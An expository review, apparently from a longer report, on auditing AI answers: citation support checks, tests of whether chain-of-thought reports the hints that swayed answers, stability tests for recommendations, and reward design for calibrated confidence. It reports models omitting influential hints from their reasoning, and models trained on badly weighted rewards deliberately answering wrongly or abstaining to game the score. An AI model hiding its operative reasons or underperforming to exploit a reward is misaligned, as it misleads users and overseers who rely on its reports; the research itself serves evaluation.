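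Auditors check whether sources support an answer by splitting it into claims that can be true or false separately, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* recommends for medical answers. For example, a model might write "The test detects 80% of cases and is safe in pregnancy" and cite a study that measured only detection. A check of the whole sentence could miss that the study doesn't support the claim about safety. Each claim also has to keep its qualifications, such as which patients a result applies to.

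*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, uses a table with a row for each claim in an answer and a column for each source the tool lists. A mark shows that the source supports the claim, so a claim with no marks in its row is unsupported. If one of six relevant claims has no mark, the rate of unsupported claims is 1/6. A separate table records which sources the answer cites for each claim, since the answer may list a source that supports the claim but cite a different one.

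Whole answers lack full support from their sources more often than single claims do. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues of medical answers from seven language models found that 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one unsupported statement.

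Research agents, which search the literature and write up what they find, have similar problems. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical questions and checked 4,649 of their citations to real papers. A language model from the GLM family judged whether each paper supported the claim, and Claude Opus gave a second verdict on those judged to be the wrong paper to cite.

| Agent's model | Real citations | Paper supports the claim | Partly supports it | Wrong paper, GLM judge | Wrong paper, Opus judge |
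|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall failure rate is 16% if only wrong papers count and 63% if partial support also counts. DeepSeek-V4 produced 72% of the citations, so the figures in the bottom row mostly reflect that model. The GLM judge graded GLM-5.1 more leniently than Opus did, but graded the other two models more strictly. The leniency affected about eight citations, too few to establish bias, but auditors would still do better to use a judge from a different model family. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between wrong papers and the quality of an answer's other grounds, so an answer with good grounds otherwise may still cite wrong papers.

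Revision can also remove support that a first draft had. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised its reports. Another agent added claims when told to reflect on its draft, but the number of supported claims did not rise in proportion. An audit of first drafts would not detect either problem.

### How far to trust the checkers

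When a language model does the checking, its mistakes affect the published rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) used conformal prediction to set a checker's threshold to catch 90% of unsupported claims. The unsupported claims used for calibration were easy to spot because they were paired with unrelated passages from the same paper. At the same threshold, the checker caught only 37% of harder claims that people had labelled as unsupported. The guarantee failed because these claims were not exchangeable with the calibration claims.

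Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and a checker wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45 claims. If it catches 90% of the unsupported claims, it flags 135 in total, which gives an estimated unsupported rate of 13.5%. If it catches 37%, it flags 82, which gives an estimate of 8.2%. The true rate is 10%, so the first estimate is too high and the second is too low. In the second case, more than half the flagged claims are false alarms and the checker misses 63 unsupported claims.

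The same paper warns that showing the checker only the beginning of each source inflates the unsupported rate severalfold, because the checker misses support further down. So a reader needs to know how the checker works and how often it errs on claims like these. Measuring that error rate requires people to label a sample by hand.

### Whether the source produced the answer

A cited document can support an answer even though the answer didn't come from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the model answers from that training and then finds a document that states the same fact and cites it, the citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally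 depends on the document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by altering the passages given to a model. The model answered questions from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. The researchers copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then ran the model again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

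The model, Qwen2.5-7B, switched to the altered passage for 13% of claims (145 of 1,123) on Wikipedia-based questions and 3% of claims (25 of 864) on questions about other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model were no more faithful overall, which makes sense because their training rewarded correct answers regardless of the citation.

When the model switches its citation to the altered passage, this shows that its citations partly follow matching words. It doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because the alteration added part of the answer to that passage. A model that never switches may still have answered from memory. Removing the cited passage would test more directly whether the answer depends on it, although the answer could stay the same because another passage supports it.

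### Whether written reasoning gives the operative reasons

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether these steps include what determined the answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the hint appears in the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (from MMLU) and graduate-level science (from GPQA). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. After reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, its reasoning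 mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

Some answers would match the hint anyway. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore measures the effect of a hint towards answer X as

P(answer = X | hint) − P(answer = X | no hint).

If a model chooses X 30% of the time with a hint and 10% without it, the hint's effect is 20 percentage points. About a third of the X answers given with the hint may have occurred without it, so leaving the hint out of the reasoning for those answers is not a fault.

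Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints given as text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%.

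| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
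| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of an expert's view, while the Sonnet judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. A model's reasoning can mention the professor and present the answer as independently derived, even if the model followed the hint. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% with the Sonnet judge, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Percentages from different hint tests are therefore hard to compare.

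Readers who see only the final answer are less likely to learn that the model was given a hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of Young's reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because a short answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a doctor who reads three medical reasons for a diagnosis would want to know if the model had taken the diagnosis from a colleague's note.

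Tests on newer models have also found gaps between stated reasons and decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 decisions in which one option was to halt a deployment. The researchers edited details of each case and compared the models' decisions and stated reasons. When a model had justified its choice by expected value, edits changed the choice in the predicted direction 59% to 88% of the time, so the stated reason had some predictive value. But when deciding whether to seek evidence, models gave this reason in 92% to 100% of cases, so it did little to distinguish one decision from another. The models also failed to mention some edits that substantially changed their decisions. They mentioned some kinds of edit far more often than others, perhaps partly because a changed number is easier to name than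 a change of wording.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two reasoning texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. If the steps hardly change when the conclusion reverses, they probably did not determine it. However, a similarity score can't show whether the few words that changed were decisive. GPT-4o was an exception. Its reasoning included specific facts under one condition and statements that it didn't know under the other.

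Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. Suppose a model fills in a checklist and then makes a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that agreement between the checklist and the decision shows only consistency, because the model may have reached the decision by a shortcut. If researchers alter the checklist so that the rule requires a different decision, and the decision stays the same, the model was not using the checklist.

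### What incomplete reasons are good for

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a network's output. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the reasoning texts failed it, but many of these passed other tests. Replacing a failed text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and up to 60% in some, so those texts did affect the answer.

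The researchers also asked each question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of Gemma's texts mentioned the professor's hint was close to 0.9, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if the attempts were independent, a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach 0.89, and a user normally reads only one text. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. Lack of space is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's results, because the texts that omitted the hint were longer.

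Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without exactly matching its computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour they are looking for. A reader who can check an argument also doesn't need to know whether it produced the conclusion. If a model guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, the proof still establishes the theorem. A doctor who reads the cited studies and finds that they support the diagnosis has doxastic justification of his own. But he can't infer that the model will be right about the next patient, because it may be relying on the make of scanner.

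People misreport their reasons too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. It would be unfair to demand complete explanations from models when no person gives them, but explanations needn't be the only evidence. Hospitals also track doctors' outcomes and ask for second opinions. Models are easier to test than people, because researchers can give a model an altered case when it has no memory of the original.

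### Recommendations that nobody can check

When a recommendation has no known right answer, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging it by how stable it is and over what range of conditions it holds. They call this range its warrant. The table shows how their procedure would classify a model's recommendation of laptops over tablets for college students, according to the first test that changes it.

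| Test | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask ten more times | No warrant |
| Restate the same decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Narrow the conditions | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the conditions | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test has strong warrant. The category of warrant helps the user decide what to find out next. If the warrant is conditional, for example, the user should check whether the students are engineers before buying laptops.

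Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models this way on 100 everyday and professional choices. GPT-5.6 Sol had no warrant for 25 of its recommendations and strong warrant for 36, while Llama 3.1 8B had no warrant for 81. A model's stated confidence was not a substitute for these tests. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini reported 100% confidence but failed both the repetition and the restatement tests.

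Vardi and Sedoc had no right answers to compare against, so they had about 21 people vote on each choice. People tended to agree more on choices where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and were significant for six of the seven models. For another 40 choices, experts had specified or reviewed the category in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's category matched theirs 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's matched 30% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

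Agreement among people is a doubtful measure, though. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, while both Claude models had strong warrant. That question has a factual answer under any fixed assumptions about passengers, so the split may reflect what people don't know. The tests also cover few conditions. If one in ten reasonable ways of narrowing the question would reverse the recommendation, eight chosen at random would include none of those reversals 43% of the time.

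The proposal draws on the idea, from the philosophers Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, that a belief has better standing if it could not easily have been false. That standard requires the belief to be true in similar circumstances, but the procedure checks only whether the recommendation stays the same, so a consistently wrong model would pass. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything, and they treat the test results as evidence of warrant rather than warrant itself.

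It seems that an answer can be justified only if it stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded. If a recommendation depends on which option comes first, nothing in the case supports it. The instability may still be informative, since Vardi and Sedoc note that it can mean the options are about equally good.

Robert Nozick asked whether a person would stop believing a claim if it were false. A hospital can test a model in a similar way if it knows which facts should reverse a recommendation, even if it does not know which drug is best. If the model prefers drug A to drug B, learning that the patient is allergic to A should change its preference, while learning the colour of the waiting room should not. A model that responds correctly to many such changes is probably basing its recommendations on the relevant facts, which is much closer to doxastic justification than stability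 alone.

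## Training models to report what their evidence supports

Besides testing trained models, developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. What the model learns about confidence therefore depends on how the program assigns rewards.

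### Rewards for answers and for confidence

Developers of reasoning models mostly use a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward for an answer is therefore its chance of being right, so a model that writes "99% sure" after every answer gets the same reward as one that states its actual chances. "I don't know" is scored the same as a mistake, so the model should always guess.

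One remedy is to score the stated confidence q as well. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With the Brier penalty alone, the reward is −(q − c)², and its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(p − q)² − p(1 − p).

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model maximizes its expected score by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected score is then −p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and −0.25 when p is 0.5. A surely wrong answer given with zero confidence therefore scores as well as a surely right one given with full confidence. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it can expect −0.24 for giving that answer with 60% confidence, but 0 for giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence.

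Adding the correctness reward removes this loophole. The reward becomes c − (q − c)², with an expected value of

p² − (p − q)².

The model still scores best by stating confidence equal to p, its answer's actual chance of being right. Doing so now gives an average score of p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by k, an honest answer has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). For any k above 1, this is negative when p is below (k − 1)/k, so the model would again do better by answering wrongly on purpose. The table gives the expected reward when the stated confidence is honest.

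| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both | Both, with the penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined reward gives a model less incentive than the binary reward does to work on problems it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 0 to 10% adds 0.10 to the binary reward but only 0.01 to the combined one.

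### The combined reward in practice

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the evidence was often incomplete. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each version on its own subject and on five or six other benchmarks, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science.

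For comparison, they trained models on the binary reward and asked them to state their confidence at test time. They also trained a separate classifier of the same size to judge whether the binary-reward model's answers were right. In the table, ECE is expected calibration error and AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, other benchmarks | ECE | AUC |
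|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
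| Mathematics, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The binary-reward model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model gets when it assigns 100% confidence to nearly every answer. The untrained model was also badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other benchmarks, so binary training worsened calibration only outside the subject the model was trained on.

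The combined reward barely reduced accuracy on the trained subject, and it improved calibration on every benchmark. But the calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that wrote "62%" after every HotpotQA answer would have an error of about zero. That model's Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the training taught the model to tell good answers from bad ones moderately well. On other benchmarks, the trained model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

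The combined-reward model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which might have helped regardless of the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the binary-reward model for the same analysis, which reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the combined-reward model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of the gain.

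One version of the mathematics model also trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, written by DeepSeek-R1, before reinforcement learning. It had the best calibration of all, with an error of 0.18 on other benchmarks, so a hospital that chose by calibration alone would have picked it. But its accuracy on those benchmarks was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%, perhaps because it lost some of its earlier knowledge.

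### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that gives a wrong answer with zero confidence scores as well as one that gives a correct answer with full confidence, so a model can score well by giving up on solving problems. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to give up. They trained Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 32.7% of the test problems and had a calibration error of 0.53. After training on the Brier penalty alone, it solved 0.60% and had a calibration error of 0.007. After training on log loss alone, it solved 0.06% and had a calibration error of 0.005.

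A language model judge classed about 99% of the outputs as abstentions in both cases. The Brier-trained model's few right answers had higher confidence than the rest, giving an area under the curve of 0.94. The model would therefore pass tests of calibration and discrimination, and only its accuracy would show that it was useless. The same thing happened when Tan and colleagues trained the 4B model on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed, where accuracy after Brier training was 1.00%.

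A badly weighted mixture can do subtler damage. With the Brier penalty doubled, a model earns a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half, so it should give up on hard questions first. The smaller Qwen 2.5 3B behaved this way on the altered HotpotQA. Compared with training on correctness alone, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when both relevant passages were present, from 43% to 23% when one was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. With equal weights, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of training on correctness alone in all three groups.

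Models don't always find such loopholes. Doubling the penalty hardly affected the 3B model's accuracy on BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems, even on the hard questions. Qwen 3 4B kept solving DeepMath problems when the penalty was doubled, but many of its outputs in those experiments were badly formatted, which makes comparisons between rewards unreliable. A reward that does no visible damage on one dataset may still do damage on another. Developers can rule out this loophole in advance by checking that the expected reward for honest answers rises with p.

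### Averaging over answer thresholds

A different line of reasoning leads to the same combined reward. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, the answer threshold is t = L/(1 + L). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that would behave well at every threshold. They first tried putting a randomly chosen t in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It even declined questions at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Moon found the same insensitivity in small models without such training.

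So they moved the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program shows the answer only if q is at least t. To train it, they average the reward over all thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, which again makes t the point where answering breaks even. The program shows the answer at every threshold up to q, so the average reward over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is

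∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2 if the answer is right, and −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2 if it is wrong.

Doubling these gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same values as c − (q − c)². A model that does well on the combined reward therefore reports confidence that serves users well on average, when their thresholds are spread evenly.

Real users' thresholds aren't spread evenly, and a developer can weight some more than others. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this general kind that gives no incentive for dishonest confidence or deliberate error amounts to a weighted average over thresholds, plus a possible bonus for being right. Choosing a reward therefore also means choosing which mistakes matter most, which is consistent with Rudner's view.

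One tested reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It comes from averaging the original penalties, which grow without limit as t approaches 1, so it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 0.7, saying 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and saying 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier version, each would lower it by 0.04. On BigMath, the 3B model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with the Brier version and 0.5 with this reward.

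A hospital might prefer a model that errs on the side of doubt, but on DeepMath the same reward reduced the 3B model's accuracy to 26%, compared with 41% for the Brier version and 42% for correctness alone. The cause may be a weak incentive on hard problems, since raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only about 0.005 to this reward. The loophole described above doesn't explain the drop, because wrong answers brought no extra reward.

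Wu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, report that their 4B model can compete with much larger ones on measures of uncertainty. On a hard mathematics test, they compared each model's ratio of right to wrong answers with and without abstaining, averaged over thresholds for abstaining. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining made the ratio 2.2 times as high for the small model and 1.2 times as high for GPT-5. Each model is compared only with itself, so the result doesn't mean the small model was right more often.

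### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also reward abstaining directly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value in between for abstaining. If that value is 0, the model should answer when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. R-Tuning, an earlier method, uses fine-tuning instead of rewards. The developer first has the model answer a set of questions. The developer then trains it to write the reference answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

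A small model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers may learn to answer everything or nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school arithmetic problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The untrained model was right on 70.1% of the answers it gave, so always answering breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Models trained at a quarter of that penalty abstained on 1% to 3% of problems, while those trained at four times that penalty abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

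The higher penalty sets a threshold of about 0.90. A model that judged each problem separately would still have answered the ones it always solved, but the trained models had learned one policy for the whole set. This might also explain why putting the threshold in the prompt failed for Wu and colleagues, although their model was larger and their problems were harder.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training the answering model with training a separate selector that decides which answers to show. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning in four ways, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. None of their changes to the training gave a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence that such training can't work.

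The selector learned to predict whether an answer was correct from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. It did better than a filter that needs fewer resources, which asks the original model whether its answer is true and calibrates the result. On new questions from TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The filter showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. With the selector, users therefore got right answers to about 26% of all questions instead of 16%, without getting more wrong ones.

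On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector also beat the filter, but its average score was below zero. A system that never answered would have scored higher. The researchers calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so a developer who recalibrated it with some marked answers from NQ-Open might do better.

All these methods need a way to grade answers. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six methods that use reinforcement learning to teach abstention and notes that all of them train on tasks where a program can check the outcome. For open-ended questions, developers often use another language model as the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), where abstaining earned 0.85 points, a Qwen model graded against an answer key learned to abstain on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. When a lenient Qwen judge graded the answers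 instead, the model abstained on 17% and got 33% wrong.

Increasing the reward for abstaining doesn't fix this, because the judge still rewards wrong answers. Making the judge stricter cut wrong answers to 4%, but it also cut right answers from 50% to 33%. These figures come from one or two runs each, and a second model was less affected. Still, a reward that provably encourages honesty does so only with respect to the judge's verdicts. If the judge marks a false claim as correct, a model trained this way should learn to assert it confidently.

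### What confidence training teaches

A model can lower its calibration error by learning to detect when an answer is wrong, or by learning only to detect when it would give different answers if asked again. Inconsistent answers are often a good sign of error, but this test fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, for example if it always says a treaty was signed in Lyon when it was signed elsewhere.

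Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to tell these apart. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and ten open models, none of them very large. The probabilities that a model gives to the options determine both quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Consistency is

1 − H / ln M,

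where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it isn't.

The researchers trained a probe, along with small sets of added weights, to predict each model's accuracy on a question before the model answered. They tested it on topics left out of the training data. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy, while the probe's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites other work which finds that untrained models' stated figures cluster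 on a few values.

For most models, though, the probe's predictions on new science and medical topics followed consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical topics and was tested on others, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, the probe predicted a high chance of success. It never predicted less than 25%, the chance level for four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

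On arithmetic the pattern reversed: the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic topics in the training and test sets resembled each other much more than the medical ones did. Yax and colleagues also found that the probes learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned to follow accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data. This suggests that the probes first pick up a general signal of consistency, then learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. They learn the latter from marked examples, which would explain why it doesn't extend to subjects missing from those examples.

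The improvement in Damani and colleagues' results seems to carry over to other datasets. On six other benchmarks, the average area under the curve was 0.54 for the untrained model and 0.68 after training on HotpotQA with the combined reward. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, its confidence has to keep up with its changing ability during training, and the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. None of these applies to Yax and colleagues' probes, which used no written reasoning, predicted fixed accuracies, and relied on added weights that left the network unable to answer questions. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach something that the probes didn't learn.

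But we would also expect this kind of transfer if the model had learned only to detect its own consistency. In nearly any subject, a model is more often wrong when it is inconsistent, so detecting inconsistency would improve calibration and ranking across subjects. The transfer that Wu and colleagues report from mathematics to SimpleQA's factual questions is even harder to interpret, because their 4B model's calibration error on SimpleQA was comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its accuracy was much lower. A model that is right on 5% of questions can be well calibrated by stating 5% confidence every time.

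One of Damani and colleagues' results counts against the simplest consistency reading, that stated confidence only reflects how often the model gives an answer. When the combined-reward model answered each question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher average accuracy than a plain majority vote. If the simplest reading were right, weighting would favour the answer that was already ahead and never change the winner. So the confidence carried some further information, perhaps about flaws in a particular piece of reasoning. However, the average included HotpotQA itself. Voting can also only help when the answers disagree, so the result doesn't show whether the model can detect an error it makes every time.

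To test whether a model's confidence follows accuracy or only consistency, researchers could use a subject absent from the training data and keep only the questions that the trained model answers the same way in all of, say, 20 attempts. If confidence follows consistency alone, it should rank right and wrong answers no better than chance, with an area under the curve near 0.5, whereas if it follows accuracy, the area should be clearly higher. With 240 right answers and 60 wrong ones, a chance-level ranking would usually give an area within about 0.08 of 0.5. Researchers should also match the questions on token probabilities, because questions with 20 identical answers can still differ slightly in consistency. They should compare questions within one topic, because otherwise a model that has only learned that it is bad at obscure facts would pass.

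Even a perfect reward can't teach a model to detect an error if nothing in its activations distinguishes that error from a true belief. Liang and colleagues found that activations helped identify one model's confident errors, which suggests that there is some difference, but their classifiers were trained on graded answers from the same dataset. A hospital's choice of remedy depends on whether training teaches the model to detect such errors or only to report how consistent its answers would be. If it teaches only consistency, the reported confidence takes less computation than asking the model 20 times, but it will be high for every patient whom the model consistently misdiagnoses because of the make of scanner. The hospital would then need to train or check the confidence on its own patients with known diagnoses, including some scanned on machines that weren't represented in the model's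 training data.

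## Requiring these standards of deployed models

Most people who rely on a model can't test it on their own cases, so they depend on the law and on the rules developers set for their models.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, describe how it wants its models to behave. It announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values in this version is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the October 2025 version is probably still a fair guide to the details.

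In that version, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly, without "excessive qualifications". It should also give the same facts however the user phrases the question, which a tester can check without knowing the right answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

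These rules are about honesty more than calibration. They require the model to convey the confidence it has, which may not match how often it is right.

Truthfulness is a default that explicit instructions can override. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its chatbot not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that it isn't sure. The model should also answer as if it didn't know when a straight answer would give away dangerous or confidential information. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare, and its usage policies may forbid companies from misleading people this way. Still, a model may say "I'm not sure" even when it has enough evidence to answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change of factual stance transparent. The change is transparent to whoever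 writes the instruction, but a patient using a company's chatbot may never see that instruction.

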